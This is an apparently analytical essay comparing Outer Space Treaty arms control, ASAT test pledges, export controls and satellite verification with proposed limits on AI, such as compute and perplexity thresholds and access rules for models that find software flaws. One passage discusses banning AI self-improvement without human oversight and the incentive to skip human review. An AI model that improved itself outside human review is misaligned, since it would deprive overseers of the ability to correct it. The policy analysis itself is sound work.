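An AI counterpart to Article IV would prohibit something that the leading powers can define, have not yet built and do not much want. The best candidate is a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of that decision. Their statement is not a treaty, so it has roughly the status that the ban on orbital weapons had in October 1963, before the 1967 treaty made that ban binding.

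Leaders would give up little by agreeing to such a ban, because they have no obvious wish to surrender their own authority. It could leave both militaries free to use AI for intelligence, early warning and planning, much as Article IV left missiles alone. It would also have a version of the FOBS problem. If an AI system recommends a strike and the president has three minutes to approve it, a human still decides, but perhaps only formally. A treaty that tried to exclude such systems would be more useful but much harder to agree on.

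States would also give up little by promising not to use AI to develop biological weapons, but the promise would add little, since the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already bans developing them by any method. A ban on lethal autonomous weapons, Harding's own example, would come late. Drones that can steer themselves through the final stretch of an attack are already flying in Ukraine, and armies value them because they keep working when the enemy jams their radio link.

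A more ambitious prohibition would cover AI systems that build better AI systems, which then do the same. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that developers must avoid such "recursive self-improvement without human oversight". It is too late to keep AI out of AI research altogether. By September 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every human workday, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

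A ban on unsupervised self-improvement could still come in time, if negotiators could agree on what counts as supervision. Delay would make the ban harder for developers to accept. As agents do more of the research, human review takes up a larger share of the time between one model and the next, so a developer gains more by skipping it. That is a good reason to sign early, although a developer that already feels held back by human review might find the ban hard to accept even now.

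### Limits that would cost a great deal

The most prominent proposal of late 2026 would restrict the models themselves. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. His scale uses its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(tᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens, the pieces a developer splits a text into, and p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Better predictions give a lower score. Developers would agree on a limit and promise not to go below it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

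Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 scored roughly 0.99 on this scale and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. As scores fell, models first became fluent in conversation, then reached expert level in cybersecurity, and most recently produced results on open problems in mathematics. It is too late to ban these abilities before they exist. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70, so a limit above that range could still be set before they appear. Stanciuc notes that Pachocki has not said where the limit should be or when it should start.

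The measure also depends on how a developer splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 800. A developer that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens reports 0.80, while one that splits it into 1,200 reports 0.67. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this problem.

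It would not answer the objection that perplexity covers only the first phase of training. The blogger thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later phases of training, so a limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

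Even with a perfect measure, these limits would require much greater sacrifices than Article IV, because they would hold back abilities that customers pay for and governments want for defence. Some people in the industry are willing to make sacrifices. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. But they wanted the tools in case a slowdown became necessary, and did not commit their companies to one. *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (Fauchet, 2026) argues that a company with stricter standards falls behind, and that limits will fail unless they become a global agreement.

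Proposed treaties usually set limits on training compute instead. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews thresholds proposed by Miotti and Wasil, Trager and colleagues, the campaign group PauseAI, and Tolga Bilge, among others. Most of these thresholds would trigger regulation, but Bilge's upper threshold would trigger an outright ban. Developers passed all of them some time ago.

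| Threshold in operations | Proposed by | A model that passed it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil | GPT-3 (2020) |
| 10²³ | Bilge, lower threshold | GPT-3 (2020) |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and colleagues | PaLM (2022) |
| 10²⁵ | PauseAI | GPT-4 (2023), by outside estimates |
| 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Bilge, outright ban | Llama 3.1 (2024) |

A ban at Bilge's upper threshold would prohibit training Llama 3.1, an open-weight model that anyone has been able to download since 2024. Raising the threshold does not necessarily help, because a ban at 10²⁶ operations could miss frontier models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports a statement by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that to train.

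Scholefield and colleagues prefer a conditional treaty, under which auditors would examine models above a threshold and could pause development if they found the risk unacceptable. Governments might accept this more easily because they could hope their own companies would pass. Other proposals go further, with the United States and China leading a coalition that would stop development short of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) but leave current applications available.

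The argument for signing early still applies to superintelligence, because nobody has built it, but the argument from low value does not, because governments that expect superintelligence to work will see it as a far greater prize than a bomb in orbit. Article II is therefore a closer precedent than Article IV. The superpowers gave up claims to the Moon while each feared that the other might get there first. A similar fear, or doubt that even the winner could control the result, might make a ban on superintelligence attractive to both sides. But a state that trained a forbidden model would have good reason to keep it secret, whereas a state that broke Article II would have to do so publicly, because a claim to territory is useful only if the claimant announces it.

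## Separating harmful from permitted uses of the same technology

No civilian operator needs a nuclear warhead in orbit, so Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty could ban such warheads without restricting civilian uses of space. Most other military space equipment has a close civilian counterpart. The R-7 rocket that launched Sputnik was also the Soviet Union's first intercontinental missile. Engineers can turn a satellite launcher into a missile mainly by replacing the satellite with a warhead, adjusting the guidance, and adding a heat shield so the warhead survives reentry.

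Missile defences are just as close to anti-satellite weapons, a term for any system meant to damage, disable or destroy a satellite. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits*, both need the same rocket motors, guidance and payload, and a satellite can be the easier target because its path is predictable. The article adds that a missile can usually climb to about half its maximum range. If v is the missile's speed when its engine cuts out and g is the acceleration due to gravity, then on a flat Earth without air

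maximum range = v² / g

maximum height = v² / 2g

An interceptor that can fly 2,000 kilometres can therefore reach satellites about 1,000 kilometres up.

Satellite repair raises the same difficulty. To refuel or repair a satellite, a spacecraft has to approach it, match its speed and take hold of it, and a spacecraft sent to disable the satellite could do the same. In 2020 the American company Northrop Grumman docked a spacecraft with an ageing communications satellite and took over its steering. In 2022 a Chinese spacecraft towed a dead navigation satellite out of the way. Both jobs were useful, but they also showed how an operator might remove a rival's satellite from service.

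### Vaynman and Volpe's theory

States have nevertheless limited many dual-use technologies. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) attributes the successes and failures of such efforts to two properties of the technology.

Two properties of a technology affect how hard it is to monitor its military use. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell military activity from civilian activity. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. When distinguishability is low, states need closer monitoring to catch cheating. The second, integration, is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. When integration is high, an inspector who checks one item may learn secrets about many others, so states resist inspection.

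| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Best prospects: long-range missiles since about 1970 | Modest prospects, with little or restricted inspection: warships |
| Hard to tell apart | Modest prospects, with intrusive inspection: nuclear energy | Worst prospects: cyber weapons, drones, satellites since about 1970 |

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapon technologies, which gave them 29 cases because some technologies changed category over time. Five cases fell into the worst category, which they call the "dead zone". The only arms control agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

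Harmful and permitted uses of satellites became harder to separate during the 1970s. Early satellites did few jobs, and American intelligence could usually tell what they were for. Later ones supported ordinary military operations as well as shipping and surveying, and crewed spacecraft could approach other objects in orbit. When the Carter administration tried to negotiate a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviets repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but they struggled to find a way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless. Two further attempts in the 1980s also failed. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections might reveal too much about American satellites.

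Missiles and space launchers became easier to tell apart over time. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, partly because Soviet missiles and launchers used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in underground silos, while launchers had grown larger and stayed on open pads. The superpowers could then limit missiles without inspections. The engineering was still similar, so differences in how states deploy a technology can separate harmful from permitted uses even when the technology itself does not.

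Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone because military and civilian systems will look alike and both will be widespread. They suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of capabilities, but acknowledge that states could then respond only after damage had occurred. The evidence for their theory is suggestive at best, since they had few cases and had to judge each property themselves. Politics may also explain some of the failures. Détente collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, although Vaynman and Volpe argue that the anti-satellite talks had already stalled.

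The theory also applies best to rules that forbid a military use and permit the civilian one. The 1963 test ban instead covered every nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, including any for digging canals, so nobody had to establish what an explosion was for. A cap on the compute used to train any AI model would likewise remove the need to establish what a model was for. But developers would lose beneficial models above the cap along with dangerous ones, and inspectors might still see commercial secrets.

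### Defining the weapon

Russia and China have tried to separate harmful from permitted uses of space technology by defining what counts as a weapon. Koskina (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and International Space Law*, recounts that they brought a draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament in 2008 and revised it in 2014. The draft would ban placing weapons in outer space. It defines such a weapon, roughly, as an object in space that someone has produced or converted to destroy, damage or disrupt other objects.

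That definition depends on purpose, which other states cannot see. A repair satellite falls outside it until its owner decides to use it as a weapon. A wider definition that covered every satellite able to grab another would also ban satellites used for repair and debris removal. The United States objected to the definition and to the lack of any means of verification. It also objected that the draft would let states build and keep ground-launched anti-satellite missiles, a type of weapon China had tested the year before the first draft.

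These objections were sound. But according to the Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral*, the United States opposed the draft for years without proposing an alternative and was often on the defensive in UN votes. The dispute continues. The Lowy Institute's October 2026 article *Golden Dome* reports that Moscow and Beijing now point to American plans for missile interceptors in orbit, while Washington calls bans on technologies unworkable. It concludes that each side offers binding rules only where it would give up little it values.

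China has since tested its own orbital interceptor. *New Details On China's Orbital Missile Interceptor Test From America's Top Commander* (Altman, 2026) describes an October test in which a Chinese satellite, Shiyan-33, fired at a missile launched from Earth. It is unclear whether the shot hit. Admiral Sam Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, said China had tried to mask the shot with a launch from the ground. *China's 'brazen' weapon test lifts veil on space warfare, US admiral says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that he called the test a new military challenge.

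The draft treaty would probably have forbidden Shiyan-33, even though China is one of the treaty's two sponsors. It would probably also forbid the weapons that the United States disclosed in September, even if they are only jammers, because its definition of a weapon includes disruption. But other states would have had to recognise Shiyan-33 as a weapon first. A commercial satellite photographed it in August, and public reports identified it as armed only after the test.

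### Forbidding an act

In April 2022 the United States tried another approach, pledging not to conduct "destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing". A direct-ascent missile climbs from the Earth straight to its target without first entering orbit. The pledge covers only the act of hitting a satellite with such a missile in a test, so nobody has to decide whether a given satellite is a weapon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) reports that the State Department called the commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties".

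Canada was the first country to join the US pledge against destructive anti-satellite missile tests, in May 2022. New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea had joined by October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). The Secure World Foundation counted 37 countries besides the United States in its *Focus Issue* in January 2025, and the total has hardly changed since. The UN General Assembly endorsed the pledge in December 2022 by 155 votes to 9, with China and Russia voting against and India abstaining. Those three countries, which are among the four that have destroyed a satellite with a missile, have not joined.

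| Test | Height of the hit | Trackable debris | Still in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, January 2007 | 865 km | More than 3,500 pieces | More than 2,500 in January 2025 |
| United States, February 2008 | About 250 km | About 175 pieces | None |
| India, March 2019 | About 280 km | About 130 pieces | None |
| Russia, November 2021 | About 480 km | More than 1,800 pieces | About 67 in February 2024 |

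The United States gave up little by making the pledge. It had not run a destructive test since 2008, and the Federation of American Scientists argues that such tests have low military value because a state can check the same equipment in missile defence trials and simulations. The Lowy Institute notes that a Pentagon planner might find it hard to trust a weapon nobody has fully tested. But the pledge still allows tests against simulated targets, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2022), and both development and use in war, according to the Secure World Foundation.

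Orbital weapons are also outside the pledge. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* lists probable Russian prototypes that reached low orbit in five different years between 2017 and 2025. China's October test would not have broken the pledge even if China had joined it. Delegates who called the pledge insufficient in 2022 complained mainly that it covered only one kind of test and left out the weapons that Russia and China most wanted to ban.

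No destructive anti-satellite missile test is known to have followed Russia's in November 2021. That is weak evidence that the American pledge not to conduct such tests has worked, because eleven years passed between the American and Indian tests without any pledge. The pledge is also easy to withdraw because Congress has not written it into law. Congress has legislated such a limit before. In 1985 it barred American tests against objects in space for as long as Moscow did the same, and the following year President Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban.

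### Forbidding an outcome

Koskina would go further and prohibit harmful results, such as debris or lethal jamming, whatever technology produced them. She cites Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as models. Neither quite fits, because Article IV bans a class of objects from orbit and the Montreal Protocol controls a list of chemicals, rather than results. Her proposal would also ban technologies capable of causing the forbidden results, which brings back the argument over definitions that she hopes to avoid.

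Debris is still a good subject for an outcome rule because radars can count it. The UN's 2007 debris guidelines already advise against deliberately creating long-lived debris. How long debris stays in orbit depends mostly on altitude, because thin air slows objects even in low orbit, and that air is several thousand times denser at 250 kilometres than at 850. The OECD gives a range of days to decades for debris at lower altitudes.

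The Chinese test of 2007 would clearly violate a rule against long-lived debris. More than 70 percent of its trackable pieces were still in orbit eighteen years later. They make up most of the 2,773 pieces that remain from all anti-satellite tests, according to the Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026). The American test of 2008 would probably comply with such a rule.

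Russia's test is harder to judge. By early 2024, less than 4 percent of the catalogued debris remained in orbit, according to the Secure World Foundation, so a rule that allowed debris to last five years would have permitted nearly all of it. Yet seven people aboard the International Space Station had to shelter in their capsules on the day of the test, and the station had to maneuver to avoid a piece of the debris the following June.

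A state also cannot predict exactly what debris an anti-satellite test will produce. India chose a low target so that the debris would fall quickly, but NASA's administrator said days later that the test had thrown 24 pieces higher than the International Space Station. Some debris stayed in orbit for more than a year. U.S. Space Command's *Russian Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Test Creates Significant, Long-Lasting Space Debris* (2021) reported 1,500 trackable pieces on the day of the Russian test, and the number of catalogued pieces later passed 1,800.

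The Federation of American Scientists suggests extending the test pledge to every test that creates debris. This outcome rule would cover a satellite that smashed another satellite, which the current pledge does not. It would still have missed the Chinese test of October 2026, which left no debris field that would endanger other spacecraft, according to sources cited in *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026). It also would not cover jamming and other non-destructive methods, which the Secure World Foundation finds are the only ones countries are using against satellites in actual conflicts.

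### Controlling exports

Suppliers can also leave the technology legal and restrict who may buy it. Seven governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 for this purpose, and it now has 35 members. Members apply a common list of controlled items through their own export laws rather than under a treaty.

The strictest controls cover any complete rocket or drone that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. The weight is roughly that of a simple nuclear warhead, and the distance is enough to matter in a war between close neighbours. Members agree to refuse almost all such sales. The threshold depends on what a rocket can do, not its purpose, so it covers satellite launchers too. A seller cannot avoid the threshold by advertising a short range with a heavy load, because members must consider how far the rocket would fly with a lighter one.

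In *Containing Missile Proliferation* (2003), the political scientist Dinshaw Mistry credits the Missile Technology Control Regime with helping to stop or slow several programmes, including the Condor II, a missile that Argentina was developing with Egypt and Iraq. The regime did not stop more determined states, including North Korea, Iran, India and Pakistan. North Korea never joined, and it became a missile supplier itself. Even the successes are hard to attribute to the regime, since Argentina was also under American pressure and had a new government that wanted better relations with Washington.

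India's experience shows that such controls can set back a civilian space programme without stopping missile development. The Agni missile, which India first tested in 1989, had a first stage built from that of an existing Indian satellite launcher. In 1992 the United States imposed sanctions over a Russian sale to India of rocket engines that burn liquid hydrogen. These engines are good for launching heavy satellites but poor for missiles, because the fuel boils away and crews cannot keep a rocket filled and ready. Russia then agreed to sell finished engines without the know-how to build them. India did not successfully fly its own version until 2014, and by then it had long-range missiles that used other fuels.

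A control list also needs updating, which is difficult if any member can veto changes. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a similar group that covers conventional arms and many dual-use goods. The group decides by consensus, and critics accuse Russia of blocking changes to its lists.

### A model that finds software flaws

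All four kinds of line are harder to apply to an AI model that can find flaws in software. Suppose a program reserves memory for a 64-character name but never checks the length. A longer name spills into neighbouring memory and can overwrite data that controls what the program does next. A model that reads the code can find the missing check, write an input that causes the spill, and confirm that the program crashes. A defender needs these steps to write and test a repair, but an attacker also needs them before shaping the input so that the program runs the attacker's commands.

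A definition based on purpose, like the one in the Russian-Chinese draft treaty, would cover a model that criminals had trained specifically to break into computers, but not frontier models, which developers build for general use. A definition based on ability would cover frontier models, but regulators would have to choose the score on a test of software skills at which a model counts as a weapon.

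The Chinese company Moonshot tried to separate the two when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to The Next Web, the company removed cyberattack material from the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent. The removal therefore cancelled only

(90.5 − 81) ÷ (90.5 − 33) ≈ 17 percent

of the improvement. A model that understands code well enough to write it can apparently work out much of the rest. Moonshot published the weights in November, so others can also try to train the missing material back in.

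A ban on breaking into other people's systems would still let defenders use any model they liked. Most countries' criminal law already bans such break-ins. Between states, the ban would be less credible than the test pledge because, as the Secure World Foundation notes, everyone knows at once who fired an anti-satellite missile, whereas jamming and cyberattacks are harder to attribute. A government could promise not to use AI for break-ins, then do so and deny it. It could also keep the promise and still collect unrepaired software flaws for later use, much as the test pledge allows states to develop the missile.

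Developers can enforce a rule about acts by making the model refuse some requests. In November 2026, Anthropic combined this with a rule about access. According to its announcement, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. A definition of dangerous models would have to treat the two alike. The access rule is useful because developers often cannot tell from a request alone whether the use is harmful. For example, a program's owner and a thief might both ask the model to find flaws in the program.

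Access rules are the closest AI counterpart to export controls, and in 2026 the US government applied export controls to models themselves. According to an October article in Lawfare, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June, and they returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Such measures can work while a model stays on its developer's servers. They do not restrict copies of published weights, and they do little to stop an approved customer from quietly reselling access.

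Controls of this kind can also hurt defenders. In 2013 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added tools for controlling "intrusion software" to their control list. Security researchers protested that they might need an export licence to warn a foreign company about a flaw in its product, and in 2017 the members exempted such warnings and help with responding to attacks. A licensing rule for models that find software flaws would need similar exemptions. It would also need a threshold. A test score is much less stable than the missile threshold of 500 kilograms carried over 300 kilometres, because a model's score can rise when a user gives it better tools or more time.

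Governments could instead forbid outcomes, such as shutting down a hospital or a power grid. This would cover any model, including one that nobody had thought dangerous, and governments would not have to judge what the model was for. But victims of a break-in may not notice it for months, and some hide it when they do. A rule about visible damage would not cover stolen data or hidden access, just as a ban on creating orbital debris does not cover jamming satellites.

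Of the four, only an access rule can keep a capable general-purpose model away from attackers while letting defenders use it, and only for a limited time. The Missile Technology Control Regime delayed some programmes by years. Open-weight models are only months behind, so approved organisations have about that long to find and fix flaws in widely used software and persuade everyone else to install the fixes.

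## Checking compliance without inspectors

A government that gives up a weapon or an AI model wants to know whether its rivals have given it up too. The Outer Space Treaty leaves each government to check on its own whether others have put weapons in orbit.

### What the treaty lets states inspect

Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty gives the parties a right to visit each other's stations, equipment and spacecraft on the Moon and other celestial bodies. The right is reciprocal, and visitors must give reasonable notice. It does not extend to orbit, as Senator Gordon Allott noted during the ratification debate (Congressional Record, 1967). It therefore excludes the thousands of satellites now circling the Earth, and no state has yet built a permanent base that it would cover.

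Two other articles help a little. Article X lets a state ask to observe another's launches, but Porteous (2025) notes in *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* that this depends on a voluntary agreement between the two. Article IX requires a state that expects to interfere harmfully with others' activities to consult them first, and lets a state that fears such interference request consultations. The Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements* explains that the other state must consult in good faith but need not accept the objector's judgment. No state appears to have ever made a formal request under the article. Consultations could clear up a misunderstanding, but a state with a bomb in orbit could take part and deny having it.

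### Why Washington accepted a ban it could not fully check

American governments usually insisted on inspection during the Cold War, as President Eisenhower did in 1960 when he first proposed banning nuclear weapons in space. Porteous describes how President Kennedy dropped the demand. In 1962 a secret committee of diplomats, defence officials and intelligence officers unanimously advised Kennedy against any ban on weapons in space. They feared foreign inspectors would learn too much about American spy satellites, whose operator, the National Reconnaissance Office, was kept secret until 1992. They also believed available instruments could not find a small warhead in orbit. Kennedy overruled them that July and asked what the United States could detect with its own systems.

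The United States could detect very little. Its military planned a satellite inspector called Program 922 and considered fitting it with detectors for nuclear material, but the programme lost its funding during the Vietnam War and never flew a test.

Senator John Sherman Cooper of Kentucky worried about this gap in 1967. At his request, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee publicly questioned Cyrus Vance, the deputy defence secretary, and General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, on 12 April. According to the Congressional Record, Vance admitted that the United States could not tell whether an individual satellite was armed, and that the Soviets might orbit one or two weapons unnoticed. But he thought they could not hide enough weapons to matter militarily. When Cooper asked how many would worry him, Vance said ten or more.

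Simple probability shows why numbers might help. Suppose American analysts had a chance p of recognising any one weapon. If the chances were independent, their chance of recognising at least one out of n would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If analysts had a one in four chance of detecting each weapon, a single weapon would probably escape, but they would have a 94 percent chance of catching at least one of ten. That figure assumes the detections are independent, and ten copies of one well-disguised satellite might all pass or all fail together. Vance may therefore have been too confident, although a sudden group of large, similar satellites would also have been a clue.

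Wheeler gave the committee several reasons to accept the remaining risk. The United States was giving up nothing it currently found attractive. A Soviet violation would not put the country at an immediate disadvantage or require it to answer with orbital weapons of its own. He also said he would rather rely on American monitoring than have a right to inspect. Cooper said he did not know all of Wheeler's reasons. One was probably the 1962 committee's fear for the spy satellites, since any right to inspect Soviet satellites would have let Soviet inspectors near American ones.

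Even sceptics of the Outer Space Treaty saw little to lose by joining it. Senator Strom Thurmond told the Senate that Moscow treated treaties as scraps of paper, but said he would vote for this one. The Soviets could orbit weapons with or without a treaty, and any party could withdraw on a year's notice. NASA's administrator, James Webb, wrote that the treaty ultimately depended on good faith.

American policy still accepts less than certainty. The standard is "effective" verification, which means being able to detect a violation in time, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2024), a research centre that advises the US government on space. The tools must be good enough to detect the smallest violation that would do serious harm. In 1967 officials could tolerate missing one bomb because it would not have upset the strategic balance.

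### What radars and telescopes reveal

States use their own radars, telescopes and other equipment, known as national technical means, to do the checking that the treaty leaves out. A radar sends a pulse towards a satellite and times the echo to find the satellite's distance. The direction of the echo and the shift in its frequency show where the satellite is going. The echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, because the pulse spreads out on the way there and again on the way back. A satellite 36,000 kilometres away returns an echo about 1.7 million times weaker than the same satellite at 1,000 kilometres. For most work in high orbits, trackers therefore use telescopes, which only have to catch reflected sunlight.

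A satellite that strays from its predicted path has probably fired its engine. For a nearly circular orbit, a change in forward speed of Δv moves it away from the prediction after time t by about

3 × Δv × t

Changing a satellite's speed by one metre per second, which is slower than walking pace, puts it about 260 kilometres from its predicted position after a day, so large manoeuvres are hard to hide from anyone who keeps watching. Radar images can also show a satellite's rough shape, and regular changes in brightness can show that it is tumbling.

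Establishing what a satellite carries is much harder. The Secure World Foundation's *Space and Verification* distinguishes monitoring, the technical ability to observe activity, from verification, which judges that activity against an agreement. It notes that nobody can verify intentions, although patterns of activity may suggest them. Even knowing the payload might not reveal its purpose. According to The Space Review, the State Department concluded in 1967 that nobody could distinguish an offensive nuclear weapon in orbit from a defensive one. The treaty avoided that problem by banning both.

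Porteous believes that the technical obstacles of the 1960s have gone and that modern sensors can detect nuclear material from significant distances. This seems too optimistic for satellites. Steve Fetter and colleagues calculated in 1990 that a typical plutonium warhead gives off about 400,000 neutrons per second. These spread out over an ever larger sphere, so the number that crosses one square metre at distance r is

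400,000 ÷ (4πr²) per second

A detector ten metres from a nuclear warhead would receive about 320 neutrons per second from it. At one kilometre it would receive one every half minute, which would be hard to distinguish from the neutrons that cosmic rays produce. In 1989, when Soviet and American scientists tested detectors on a real warhead aboard a cruiser in the Black Sea, a detector on a Soviet helicopter picked up the warhead from some tens of metres away.

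An inspecting satellite would probably have to come so close to its target that the target's owner could easily mistake the approach for an attack. Porteous therefore proposes agreed approach paths and minimum distances. She also wants advance notice of satellites with nuclear power sources, because these could set off false alarms. These rules would help when a state consents to inspection, but they would not force any state to consent.

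### The satellite agencies that nobody built

By the late 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union could check much of each other's military activity using satellite images, while most other governments had to rely on what those two reported seeing. In 1978 France proposed an international satellite monitoring agency that would make such images available to all UN members.

The French government wanted to build its proposed satellite monitoring agency in three stages. At first the agency would have only a centre to interpret images supplied by states with satellites. It would then set up ground stations to receive data directly from those satellites, and finally acquire satellites of its own. It would mainly observe the Earth, both to check disarmament agreements and to investigate disputes. Compulsory and voluntary contributions, along with fees from states that used the service, would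 fund it.

The plan had a serious weakness. A government could report a suspected violation, but the agency would need the accused state's consent to investigate. The Security Council could also order an investigation, though any permanent member could veto it.

The General Assembly voted 121 to 0 to study an international satellite monitoring agency, with 18 abstentions that included both superpowers (Dorn, *Peacekeeping Satellites for the United Nations*, 1986). In the resulting UN study, *The Implications of Establishing an International Satellite Monitoring Agency*, experts estimated that even the complete agency would cost well under 1 percent of annual world arms spending. That spending was then roughly 500 billion dollars, so 1 percent was about 5 billion dollars a year. A further General Assembly resolution, *Monitoring of disarmament agreements and strengthening of international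 security* (1982), passed by 126 votes to 9, with 11 abstentions.

Cost does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Dorn (1987) writes in *Peacekeeping Satellites* that governments were at first enthusiastic but not committed. The first two stages also depended on data from the superpowers, which had little reason to share it. Dorn writes that even Canada, an ally, did not regularly receive American satellite data, and he accuses the American arms industry of wanting to protect a monopoly. French interest then faded, and in 1986 France launched its own civilian imaging satellite, SPOT 1. In the early 1990s a group of western European states opened an image-analysis centre in Spain, which now serves the European Union. The centre resembles the first stage of the French plan, but on a regional scale and among allies.

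Canada studied a system called PAXSAT, which the article *PAXSAT* describes as a scaled-down version of the French agency that suited the political climate better. Spar Aerospace's *PAXSAT 'A'* (1985) examined how one satellite could observe others and help determine their purpose. A second design, PAXSAT B, would observe armaments on the ground in selected regions. External Affairs Canada's *PAXSAT concept* (1987) presented the idea to a wider audience. Canada intended to use civilian technology and to operate the system for the parties to a particular treaty. PAXSAT needed a treaty to verify, but the Conference on Disarmament never produced one on space weapons.

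Most proposals for international verification bodies failed. Dorn lists 28 made between 1945 and 1989, including a Soviet one from 1988. The only worldwide body on the list that states created was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities. Its inspectors mostly check countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, so the nuclear powers could support it without opening their own arsenals to inspection.

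### Cosmos 2553 and the Security Council veto

In February 2024 the White House confirmed that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon that would violate the Outer Space Treaty if deployed. Officials later said the weapon was a satellite carrying a nuclear device. President Putin denied any plan to put nuclear weapons in space.

A single such device could do enormous damage, so officials today could not tolerate missing one or two, as officials in 1967 could with orbiting bombs. Porteous cites a study by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which found that one small nuclear explosion at high altitude could disable every unhardened satellite in low orbit within weeks to months. Roughly 90 percent of satellites are in low orbit, and commercial operators often leave out radiation protection to save money.

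Public attention turned to Cosmos 2553, a satellite that Russia had launched on 5 February 2022. Russia said the satellite was testing equipment under exposure to radiation. It flew about 2,000 kilometres up, in a region that other operators generally avoid. In May 2024 Mallory Stewart, a senior State Department official, said that radiation there was higher than in lower orbits but not high enough for the accelerated tests that Russia described. American officials believed the satellite was connected to the weapons programme but did not say that it carried a nuclear device.

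Reuters reported in April 2025 that radar data from the private tracking company LeoLabs suggested the satellite had been tumbling, perhaps because it was malfunctioning. Another company, Slingshot Aerospace, saw the satellite's brightness vary and later thought it had stabilised. Anyone with good instruments could therefore check the satellite's orbit and rotation, but the main claim, that it was connected to a nuclear weapon, rested on American intelligence that the public could not examine.

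The legal position was also awkward for Washington, because Article IV bans placing a nuclear weapon in orbit but not developing one. McNamara had made the same point in Moscow's favour in 1967. The United States and Japan therefore proposed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban and calling on states not to develop nuclear weapons for use in orbit. On 24 April 2024 thirteen members voted for it, Russia vetoed it, and China abstained. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, argued that Russia would not have used its veto if it had no such plans.

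The veto is suggestive, but it proves less than Sullivan claimed. Russia said that the resolution singled out one class of weapon. It wanted a ban on all weapons in space, which Washington had long opposed. Russia's alternative failed in the Council on 20 May, with seven votes in favour, seven against and one abstention. In December the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, backed the ban on weapons of mass destruction in orbit by a large majority, with Russia voting against, but its resolution did not provide for inspectors. In September 2025 Porteous still described the Russian weapon as under development.

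In her view, the political case for inspection is now much stronger than it was in 1963, when Secretary of State Dean Rusk wrote that "unforeseen events" might make "additional assurance" desirable. But a country building such a weapon has the most reason to refuse. Inspection before launch would be the most useful kind, because nobody would have to approach a satellite in orbit. It would bring foreign inspectors into military launch sites, though, which worried the Americans as much as the Soviets in the 1960s.

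### What outsiders can see of AI

Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers favour limits on compute partly because it is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". A large data centre is a physical object that uses a lot of electricity and has to get rid of the heat. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile updated in November 2026 by a research group that studies trends in AI, shows how much an outsider can learn from these physical signs.

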